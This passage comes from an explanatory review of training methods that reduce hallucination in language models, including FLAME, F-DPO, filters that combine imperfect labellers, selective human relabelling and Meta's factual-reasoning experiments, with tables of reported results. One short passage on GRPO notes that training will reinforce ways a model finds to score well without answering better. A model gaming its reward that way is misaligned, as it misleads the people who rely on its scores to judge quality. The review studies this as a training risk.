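Lin and colleagues think this happens because the retrieved passages contain facts the model doesn't know, so training on them teaches it to assert things it doesn't know. Suppose the chosen answer about stale bread, written using an encyclopedia article, mentions that the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Boussingault showed in 1852 that bread goes stale even when it can't lose moisture. The rejected answer, written from memory, gives only a general explanation. The chosen answer is true and more informative, so the label is correct.

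A model that has never learned about Boussingault can make the chosen answer more probable in two ways. It can memorise this fact, which helps with one question, or it can become more likely to name a scientist and a year in general, which helps with every pair of this kind. If someone then asks why onions make people cry, the model may well name a scientist and a year, and they will probably be wrong.

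The rejected answer adds to the damage because DPO lowers the probability of its general wording, which is a sensible way to write when one doesn't know the details. Supervised training on the retrieval biographies has no rejected answers, which may be why it lowered the model's score by only 3.4 points, compared with 15.6 for DPO.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) puts the first half of this argument in a more general form. Its hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model meets unfamiliar questions with a kind of educated blind guess:

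$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, y_i)$$

Here *y_i* is the training answer to unfamiliar question *i*, *L* is the training loss, and *P* is a single set of answer probabilities used for all unfamiliar questions. Because *P* can't depend on the question, the best *P* under the usual loss matches the frequencies of the answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data. If nine in ten of those questions had a confident, specific answer and the tenth had "I don't know", the model will give a confident, specific answer to nine in ten unfamiliar questions. In the experiments, as test questions became less familiar, predictions moved towards the training answers for unfamiliar examples.

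*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a second drawback: models learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning, and as they learn them, they make more mistakes about things they already knew. Most of this evidence comes from short questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also points out that earlier studies tended to mix several kinds of knowledge in one training set, which makes it hard to tell which kind did the harm.

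### Self-written answers and known facts

Lin and colleagues recommend training the model only on its own answers, so that it doesn't learn from unfamiliar facts. But those answers can contain claims the model made up, which are also outside its knowledge.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested how much this matters in supervised training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,500 conversations from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, and changed only the answers. One version followed FLAME and used the model's own answers to factual prompts. Another took the model's own answers and removed the claims that Wikipedia didn't support. A third kept the human answers but removed every claim that the model couldn't recall. For that version, GPT-5-mini wrote five questions about each claim and the untrained Qwen3 answered each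 one twice. A claim stayed if at least two questions drew a reply that implied it and no more than two drew a reply that contradicted it. The results are for 500 biographies:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Self-written, as in FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Self-written, unsupported claims removed | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
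| Human-written, only claims the model can recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Answers the model wrote itself did no better than human ones. Accuracy was highest with human text from which the researchers had cut claims unfamiliar to the model. This suggests that accuracy depends on whether the model knows the facts, and that who wrote the text is only a rough guide to that. However, the model trained on the edited text refused half the requests and gave half as many supported claims, though nearly all its refusals were about people whom the ordinary model had described wrongly.

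Becker and colleagues didn't test DPO, where self-generated answers have another advantage. A fact checker can compare several of them, so made-up claims tend to end up in the rejected answer. The benefit may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared self-generated pairs with pairs from other sources under the same DPO procedure and found that the self-generated pairs helped mainly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as maths. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the source made little difference. A developer could therefore reasonably use self-generated answers for factual questions and human ones for everything else.

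### Separate pairs for separate goals

FLAME's main experiment used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and compared FLAME with a standard procedure that did not treat facts specially. The standard model first learned from 3,200 human answers in Open Assistant, plus some examples of how to grade answers. It then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and graded them itself from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the instruction. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

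FLAME changes both stages:

1. The standard supervised model reads each prompt and decides whether a good answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Of the 3,200 original prompts, 1,013 were factual.
2. In supervised training, human answers remain for the other prompts. For factual ones, the pretrained model writes ten answers of its own, with five similar prompts and their human answers as a guide.
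3. The resulting model writes four answers to each new prompt and grades them for instruction-following, as in the standard procedure. This gave 18,603 pairs.
4. For factual prompts, a separate checker splits the same four answers into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. The answers with the highest and lowest factual precision make a second pair, unless their instruction-following grades differ by more than 0.5. This gave 4,211 pairs.
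5. DPO trains on both sets of pairs.

Here is how the two kinds of pair might come out for the coffee prompt:

| Answer | Instruction-following grade | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.67 | 60% |
| B | 4.33 | 85% |
| C | 4.33 | 50% |
| D | 3.00 | 75% |

A beats D in the instruction-following pair, and B beats C in the factuality pair. The factuality label is informative because B and C follow instructions equally well, so the model is less likely to learn the wrong lesson from it. The instruction-following label still ranks A above D even though A is less accurate, and the method does not remove that label.

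If D had a precision of 90%, it would be the most accurate answer and C the least. Their grades differ by 1.33, which exceeds the 0.5 limit, so the method would drop the factuality pair. Each grade is the average of three gradings. If those are whole numbers, grades differ in steps of a third, so the limit in effect allows a difference of at most a third of a point. Factuality pairs therefore never train the model to give up much helpfulness for accuracy. The limit applies in both directions, so it also discards pairs in which the more accurate answer is clearly the more helpful one.

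### Where the 5.6 points came from

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the standard model's on the 805 general requests in AlpacaEval. FActScore measured accuracy on biographies and on the 241 AlpacaEval requests that called for facts.

| Supervised stage | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Factual requests: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
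| Standard | Instruction-following | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 |
| Standard | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 |
| Standard | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 |
| FLAME | Instruction-following | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 |

The complete method, in the last row, raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points and had a win rate of 51.2%. Its biographies contained slightly more correct claims than the standard model's and 6.5 fewer incorrect ones. Training on factuality pairs alone produced biographies that were nearly as accurate, but they had about one-fifth fewer correct claims and the win rate fell to 40.8%, which shows the conflict between factuality and helpfulness that the mixed training was meant to resolve.

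The preference labels account for only part of the 5.6-point gain. Adding factuality pairs raised the biography score by 2.6 points after standard supervised training and by 1.6 after FLAME's version. The rest came from the change in the supervised stage, which used no fact checker. On factual requests, the pairs accounted for a larger share, 3.4 to 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained.

With 805 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so 51.2% shows no clear difference. That is all Lin and colleagues needed to show, but the test could easily miss a drop in helpfulness on factual requests. Only 30% of the requests called for facts, and FLAME mostly does not affect the others. If it lowered the win rate by five points on factual requests and changed nothing else, the overall win rate would fall by just 1.5 points.

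None of the fine-tuned models was as accurate as the pretrained Llama-2 with a few sample biographies in its prompt, which had a FActScore of 53.1. FLAME recovered about half of the accuracy that standard fine-tuning had lost. But the pretrained model wrote much less, with 15 correct claims per biography against FLAME's 26. Meta's Llama-2-Chat had the highest win rate in the study, at 66.2%, and the lowest FActScore, at 33.2.

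The sample answers about Marianne McAndrew, an obscure actress, illustrate the gain. The standard model wrote a detailed list that named the wrong actor as her husband. FLAME's answer was shorter and had fewer such details, but it dated the film of *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early.

### What happened when parts of the method changed

Lin and colleagues also varied how they built the factuality pairs. These runs all used the standard supervised stage and both kinds of pair, so the first row repeats a result from above.

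| Factuality pairs | Win rate | Biographies: FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 51.7% | 44.9 |
| From all prompts, without sorting | 46.8% | 46.8 |
| Checking only sentences classified as factual | 51.3% | 42.9 |
| Every pair with a precision gap of at least 0.2 | 50.7% | 45.0 |
| Best and worst on a combined score | 50.1% | 45.1 |

Sorting the prompts lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the win rate by five. A fact checker is of little use for a story about a pig on the moon, because no Wikipedia article supports it.

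Sorting sentences as well, so that ones like "Of course" are not checked, removed most of the gain. The model that did the sorting made too many mistakes, such as deciding that "It was succeeded by the Commodore 128" needed no checking. Errors in sentences like that one then did not count against an answer.

The last row counts somewhat against using separate pairs. The researchers added the instruction-following grade to five times the factual precision, and used the total to pick the pairs that would otherwise have been about factuality alone. Accuracy was the same, and the win rate was 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction-following pairs were apparently still included, so this doesn't test a single score for everything, but it gives little reason to think that the careful filtering in step 4 was essential.

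### The checker and the reproduction

FLAME's fact checker agreed only weakly with people. Lin and colleagues tested several versions on answers in which people had marked the errors. They ranked the answers by the number of errors each version found, then compared that ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The version they adopted, a 7-billion-parameter Llama with ten Wikipedia passages, scored 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, it agreed with people about which of two answers had more errors 67% of the time. Using five passages lowered τ to 0.32, and checking whole sentences instead of claims lowered it to 0.25. The 70-billion-parameter supervised model did no better as a checker, at 0.31.

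Even 67% may overstate how useful the checker was. Long answers tend to contain more errors, so part of the agreement could come from length alone. Training also used the share of correct claims instead of the number of errors. But the training pairs had the best and worst of four answers, which are easier to tell apart than two random answers.

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction in which they retrained all four main 70-billion-parameter models. Accuracy held up better than helpfulness:

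| Measure | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME's FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Win rate against the standard model | 51.2% | 37.7% |

A win rate of 37.7% is far too low to be due to chance, so in this run FLAME clearly made the model less helpful, as measured by the judge. The reproduction isn't exact, because Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models and the original GPT-4 judge was no longer available. Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for both. A different instruction-following grader would change which answers count as helpful and which factuality pairs are kept under the 0.5 limit. At the least, the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness depends on components that other developers don't have.

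Amatya and colleagues also applied FLAME and four other factuality methods to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded that none significantly improved it. This is a harder test because Meta had already trained the model extensively to follow instructions.

### F-DPO: correcting existing pairs

FLAME requires generating new answers, splitting them into claims and searching Wikipedia. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a much simpler method, F-DPO. It labels each answer in existing preference pairs with a value *h*, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement. If the chosen answer is labelled 1 and the rejected answer 0, F-DPO swaps them. When accuracy and helpfulness conflict, FLAME drops the pair, while F-DPO always ranks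 the more accurate answer higher.

The method also changes the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\,]\big)\Big]$$

As before, *g* measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The new term is a margin, much like the one in multi-objective DPO. If both answers have the same label, the margin is zero and the formula is ordinary DPO. If only the rejected answer has a hallucination, the gap in *g* between the two answers must be larger by λ to reach the same loss.

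If β is 0.1 and λ is 100, the value Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, the expression inside σ starts at −10 for a pair that differs in factuality. The correction is then proportional to 1 − σ(−10), which is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary pair. This difference grows with the gap in *g*. When the gap reaches 20, the correction for an ordinary pair has dropped to 0.12, while the pair that differs in factuality still gets nearly the full correction. Raising λ above 100 would therefore change little, which fits the diminishing returns the researchers saw.

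### Where the labels came from

The pairs came from Skywork's public preference data, so the models being trained hadn't written the answers. An AI judge, told to be extremely strict, labelled an answer 1 if it contained any factual error, unsupported claim or logical contradiction, or if it was vague or left out a critical fact. To make more rejected answers, the researchers also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. After the swaps, only the rejected answer had a fault in 20,000 of the 45,000 training pairs, neither answer did in 15,000, and both did in 10,000.

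A yes-or-no label for a whole answer penalizes long answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a 4-claim answer is free of errors 81% of the time and a 20-claim answer 36% of the time. A perfect judge would find only the short answer error-free in 52% of such pairs, and only the long answer in 7%. The swaps would then mostly turn preferences for long answers into preferences for short ones, even though each claim is equally likely to be true in both. The strict instructions partly offset this by penalizing missing facts, but the label then no longer measures factuality alone.

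### The result and its judge

Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their headline result is for Qwen3-8B on held-out prompts from the same data. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Training | Factuality score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
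| None | 5.26 | 42.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.14 | 30.2% |
| Swapped labels only | 6.32 | 28.0% |
| Margin only | 7.14 | 15.0% |
| Swapped labels and margin | 7.90 | 8.4% |

The rate fell fivefold, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Swapping the labels alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from the margin. The formula suggests why. Without the swap, a pair whose chosen answer has the hallucination gets a margin of the opposite sign, so the expression inside σ starts at +10 and the correction is close to zero. The margin alone therefore makes training ignore the misordered pairs and learn from the correctly ordered ones. Adding the swap lets training use the misordered pairs too. For Gemma-2-9B, however, ordinary DPO with swapped labels did about as well as the full method.

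An AI judge both labelled the training data and graded the trained models, and its prompts for both tasks included no source to check the answers against. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared errors. The prompts did differ, with only the grading prompt including an instruction not to be harsh, and the grades correlated at 0.8 with human annotations on a sample of answers. But a judge relying on memory may accept a plausible invented name or date. FLAME's pilot gives reason to expect such errors from training on other writers' answers, so this test can't show whether F-DPO avoids them.

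The grades also reflect things other than factuality. In one published example, a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the ordinary DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1, on the grounds that it promoted illegal and unethical actions. It gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate could therefore come from better refusals.

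Tests outside the training data gave mixed results. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, F-DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This is good evidence of a real effect, though on short answers. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o-mini again did the grading, the untrained models already had few hallucinations and most changes were small. Qwen3-8B, the model with the headline result, got slightly worse, with its hallucination rate rising from 1.7% to 3.0% and its helpfulness score falling from 8.21 to 8.00.

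## Combining imperfect labellers: agreement filters, added checks and selective human review

A developer who can't find one reliable labeller can try combining several unreliable ones. The simplest way is an agreement filter, which keeps a preference pair only if every labeller picks the same answer. Suppose two labellers are each right on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. Among those pairs,

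$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.5625}{0.625} = 90\%$$

The agreement filter discards three in eight pairs and reduces the error rate from 25% to 10%. This is worthwhile if extra pairs are easy to produce and the labellers' errors are independent.

### Two weak metrics and one-sentence summaries

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used a filter like this to train models to summarise more accurately. Their summaries are easier to label than long-form answers because each one is a single sentence that a metric can check against its source document.

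The method has four steps.

1. The model writes two summaries of a document. One is the best result of beam search, which tracks several likely wordings at once. The other is either the second-best result or the product of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word.
2. Two metrics score both summaries. SBERTScore measures how close the summary is in meaning to the nearest sentence in the document. SummaC estimates whether the document's sentences imply the summary.
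3. Each metric votes for the summary it scored higher. Using votes avoids having to put two unrelated scales together.
4. If the votes match, the pair goes into DPO training. If not, the program discards it.

The two summaries are usually almost the same. If they differ only in whether a fire injured four people or fourteen, the words before the number have the same probability in both and cancel out of the DPO loss, so the model can't learn a preference for length or style from the label. For BART, a small summarisation model, Ye and colleagues also tried pairing the beam search result with a very different, randomly sampled summary. On news articles, these pairs led to a score of 72.0 on AlignScore, a separate metric for whether a document supports a summary, compared with more than 86 for both kinds of similar pair.

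They compared the filter with two other sources of labels: human preferences for overall quality, which were available only for the Reddit posts, and a rule from earlier work that always prefers the best beam search result. The table gives AlignScore.

| Documents and model | Before preference training | Human feedback | Beam search rule | Two metrics with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, BART | 61.9 | – | 62.0 | 86.6 |
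| News, GPT-J | 59.7 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| News, Llama-3.2 | 86.1 | – | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| News, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 82.5 | – | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Reddit, BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Reddit, Llama-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 89.1 | – | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The filtered labels gave the best score every time, although the two newer models gained less than three points. AlignScore and SummaC both test whether the document implies the summary, so they may share some mistakes. No human checked the summaries. When GPT-4o mini compared overall quality, it preferred the models trained on human feedback in 57% to 61% of comparisons. It also preferred the models as they were before preference training in seven of eight tests. Its explanations mostly mentioned detail, which the filter-trained models had learned to leave out.

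Using two metrics helped more consistently than filtering did. Training on one metric lowered AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs, while training on both never did. Adding the filter discarded 27% to 37% of pairs and raised the score in 11 of 16 settings, but lowered it in the other five. The average gain was 1.5 points, most of which came from three settings with the older models on news.

Even that comparison may overstate the filter's benefit. Without the filter, a disputed pair apparently enters training twice, with opposite labels. The combined DPO loss for the two copies is lowest when training leaves the model's preference between the two summaries unchanged, so these pairs hold the model close to where it started. Some of the filter's benefit could come from removing this effect.

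### When labellers share mistakes

The two metrics disagreed on about 30% of pairs, but that rate alone isn't enough to determine how accurate the remaining labels are. If the metrics made independent errors and each was right 82% of the time, they would disagree that often, and 95% of the labels they agreed on would be correct. They could also disagree on 30% of pairs if each was right only 65% of the time but they shared enough mistakes, in which case only 71% of the agreed labels would be correct. A developer needs some trusted labels to tell these cases apart.

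The next table returns to two labellers who are each right 75% of the time, and varies the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.56 | 83.5% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |

The filter does nothing when errors are fully shared. The middle rows are close to correlations that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured among AI judges. The average was 0.21 for five small open models, each with two prompts, and 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of the test pairs, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For two judges that are each right 92% of the time, an agreement filter would cut the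 error rate from 8% to under 1% if their errors were independent, but only to about 5% if the correlation were 0.56.

Adding judges helps less than one would hope. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

By this formula, the ten open judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had labels from 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" are probably matters of opinion, because the sample deliberately included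 items on which people disagreed. But on a separate test of preference pairs, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two, and the best single judge scored 95.5%, against 92.7% for the majority vote.

An agreement filter also never corrects a label, because it keeps a pair only when the labellers already agree on it. All of the improvement comes from discarding pairs, and the discarded pairs tend to be hard.

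Suppose half the pairs are easy, with each labeller right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 55% of the time. Within each half, the labellers' errors are independent. The filter keeps about 90% of the easy pairs but only 50% of the hard ones. Overall, 85% of the surviving labels are right, but among the hard pairs only 60% are, barely better than the 55% from one labeller alone.

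The errors in this example have an overall correlation of 0.21, the same as among the open judges, even though the two labellers share no bias. Difficulty alone can therefore produce that much correlation, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause in practice. When Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, this grouping explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

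Hossain and colleagues tried to correct for errors that judges share by using two filters. One gives less weight to judges whose errors are correlated, and the other checks for support outside a vulnerable group of judges. Neither beat a plain majority vote on eight factual-accuracy datasets.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), better labellers improved the data much more than requiring two labellers to agree. The researchers started with public preference pairs that already had labels, kept those that a reward model agreed with, and asked people to check the kept labels. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one older model and 72% of those kept by another. Requiring both models to agree gave 71%, which was no better than using the second model alone. Two newer models, which the researchers had built with the help of human-checked labels, scored 78% and 84% separately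 and 86% together.

### Discarding or swapping disputed pairs

When several labellers disagree with an existing label, a developer can discard the pair or swap the chosen and rejected answers. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested both options on four preference datasets. A pair counted as unreliable if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li then trained Llama-3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a model trained on the original data.

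| Dataset | Wins or ties after discarding | Wins or ties after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 77.0% | 55.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 75.0% | 49.5% |

Because ties count as successes, a figure a little over 50% doesn't mean the model improved. A separate reward model gave clearer results. Discarding raised the average reward score on all four datasets, while swapping lowered it on three.

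Many disputed pairs had problems that swapping the preferred and rejected answers could not fix. Yeh and Li read 50 disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up.

Swapping labels also requires a more reliable labeller than discarding pairs, because a mistaken swap adds a false label while a mistaken deletion only loses a pair. In the Skywork checks, people agreed with 60% of the swaps proposed jointly by the two older reward models and 92% of those proposed by the two newer ones. F-DPO swaps labels based on a single AI judge's decision, so every swap carries this risk.

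### Adding a fact check to a preference score

Agreement filters work best when the labellers are trying to measure the same thing. A preference reward model and a fact checker aren't, so their disagreements often mean that one answer is more appealing and the other more accurate. FLAME puts such judgements in separate pairs, and multi-objective DPO puts one of them in the loss as a margin. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add them together before choosing the pair:

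$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here *r*_RM is the preference reward model's score, and each *a_i* is the result of a check. A language model first selects the checks that apply to the request. The factuality check lists the claims on which two answers differ, searches for evidence about those claims, and scores each answer 0 or 1. The instruction check writes and runs a small program to test requirements such as a word limit. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and call the system RewardAgent.

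Checking only the differences saves a lot of work. The two answers about stale bread both describe how starch crystallises, so only their advice about refrigerators needs checking. A mistake that appears in both answers goes unnoticed, but finding it wouldn't help to choose between them.

When two signals are added with equal weights, the one with the wider range of scores has more influence on the result. Suppose the reward model scores the short bread answer 0.6 and the long one 0.9, while the factuality check gives the short answer 1 and the long one 0. The short answer wins by 1.6 to 0.9. If the reward model used a scale ten times as large, its scores would be 6 and 9, and the long answer would win by 9 to 7 despite failing the factuality check.

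The base reward model was ArmoRM, and GPT-4o mini ran the checks. The table shows how often each version chose the right answer from a pair.

| Labeller | Chat questions (RM-Bench) | Knowledge questions (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 56% | 52% |
| ArmoRM plus a direct score from GPT-4o mini | 55% | 59% |
| RewardAgent, evidence from GPT-4o mini's memory | 73% | 68% |
| RewardAgent, evidence from Google | 72% | 61% |

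Asking GPT-4o mini only for a score added nothing on chat questions. The same model was far more useful when the system made it find the differences between the answers and examine them one at a time. Searching Google made the results worse, possibly because it returned irrelevant material.

The DPO experiment used a cheaper version of RewardAgent, in which Llama-3 8B ran the factuality check. This version scored eight self-generated answers to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed the pair, as usual.

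| Labels used to train Zephyr-7B | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 |
| RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, ArmoRM's labels lowered the model's score by three points. The added checks prevented that drop but did little to improve accuracy further. The TruthfulQA scores are harder to interpret because UltraFeedback contains questions from that test. Neither test involves long answers, and for those a factuality score of 0 or 1 is as crude as F-DPO's yes-or-no label.

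### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Having people review only the pairs that software is likely to mislabel can reduce labelling costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 2026 prices starting at $1 per human label. At that price, labelling 10,000 pairs by hand would cost $10,000. If AI labelled them all at a cent each and people relabelled 6%, the total would be about $700.

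Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose those pairs with a reward model.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. If the chosen answer scores far higher, the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, and the method trusts it.
3. If the chosen answer scores about the same or lower, the label is doubtful, and people relabel a batch of such pairs. In the most extreme cases, the program swaps the label without asking anyone.
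4. A new reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and several copies of each human label. The process repeats for a few rounds, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

The researchers tried this on a dialogue dataset, using its existing human labels for 6% of the pairs, and on a dataset of Reddit summaries, using existing human labels for 7%. They then trained models with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each model's answers with those of a model without preference training.

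| Source of labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting the pairs with this method worked much better than choosing them at random, particularly for dialogue. The method also beat full human labelling, perhaps because it left noisy human labels out of the reward model's training, but only by about two points and with another AI model as the judge.

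The selection finds labels that don't fit the pattern of GPT-4o's other labels, so it can't find mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, for example, the reward model will learn to prefer them too, and the affected pairs will look like the most trustworthy ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, and the check is meant to catch major misunderstandings of the task.

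A random sample of pairs is better than a selection of difficult ones for finding a shared bias. If people check 300 random pairs and find that an AI labeller is wrong on 20% of them, a developer can estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points and compare its errors on long and short answers. Pairs selected for difficulty can't provide that estimate. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also uses a small set of human labels alongside a larger set of AI labels, and defines bias as any difference between the two sources' probabilities of preferring an answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend around 100 trusted labels for estimating how far judges share mistakes. It therefore makes sense to use part of the human labelling budget on random pairs and the rest on doubtful ones.

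Developers must also decide what to ask people for. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for dividing a fixed budget between collecting correct answers and collecting comparisons of AI-generated answers. They designed it for statistical estimation rather than chatbot training, but long-form question answering involves a similar choice, since the same money could pay for one careful fact check or many quick preference judgements.

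In the Skywork experiments, Liu and colleagues found that human review helped more when it was more careful. The reward model's average benchmark score started at 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points when reviewers saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that question would need, and by 3.2 when they also had search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol. Reviewers had to use a search engine for questions that needed fact-checking, and couldn't leave the decision to an AI assistant.

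Those human labels also improved labels on other pairs, because the AI judges' prompt for each new pair included similar pairs that people had already checked. After eight rounds, the full process produced a reward model that scored 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version with no human guidance. These benchmarks cover chat, maths, coding and safety, so the gain could be different for long factual answers.

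## Training directly against a fact checker: Meta's factual reasoning experiment

To build preference pairs, a fact checker scores a model's answers once, before training starts. In online training, it also scores the new answers the model writes as it learns. Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta tried both approaches on the same model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper revised in July 2026. The two trained models were almost equally accurate, but an AI judge usually preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained on pairs.

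The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wanted it to reason in writing before it answered. Other reasoning models had done badly on facts. On six sets of long-form questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this kind of reasoning.

The researchers used Llama 4 to write 7,000 training questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. For 3,000 of them, they had Llama-3.1 write ten answers per question, with reasoning, and then trained it to imitate the most accurate of the ten. They used the other 4,000 questions for the preference pairs and the online training.

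### Matching the pairs by length

For each of those 4,000 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured their factual precision with VeriScore. Of the 45 possible pairs, they kept the one with the largest gap in precision that met two conditions:

- The gap was more than 10 percentage points.
- The chosen answer's length was within 10% of the rejected answer's.

They dropped any question without such a pair, which left about 3,700 pairs. Here is how the rule would work on five made-up answers:

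| Answer | Factual precision | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 180 words |
| B | 80% | 290 words |
| C | 70% | 310 words |
| D | 55% | 300 words |
| E | 50% | 420 words |

A and E have the largest gap, but A is less than half as long as E. The rule therefore picks B and D, which are 25 points apart and nearly the same length. A is the most accurate answer, but no other answer is close to its length, so it never enters training.

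Matching the lengths keeps DPO from learning simply to write less, but it doesn't ensure that both answers address the question equally well.

### A reward for every new answer

For online training, the researchers used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes four answers to a question.
2. Software scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the average of the four scores from each one.
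4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, in proportion to the difference.
5. The updated model writes the answers to the next question.

Unlike DPO, GRPO takes the size of each gap into account. It also scores answers from the current model. If the model finds a way to score well without answering better, training will reinforce it, even if no earlier answer used it.

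The score combines accuracy, detail and relevance:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total. The last term is worth μ if the original Llama model, acting as judge, rates the answer above a reference answer it generated itself, and zero otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

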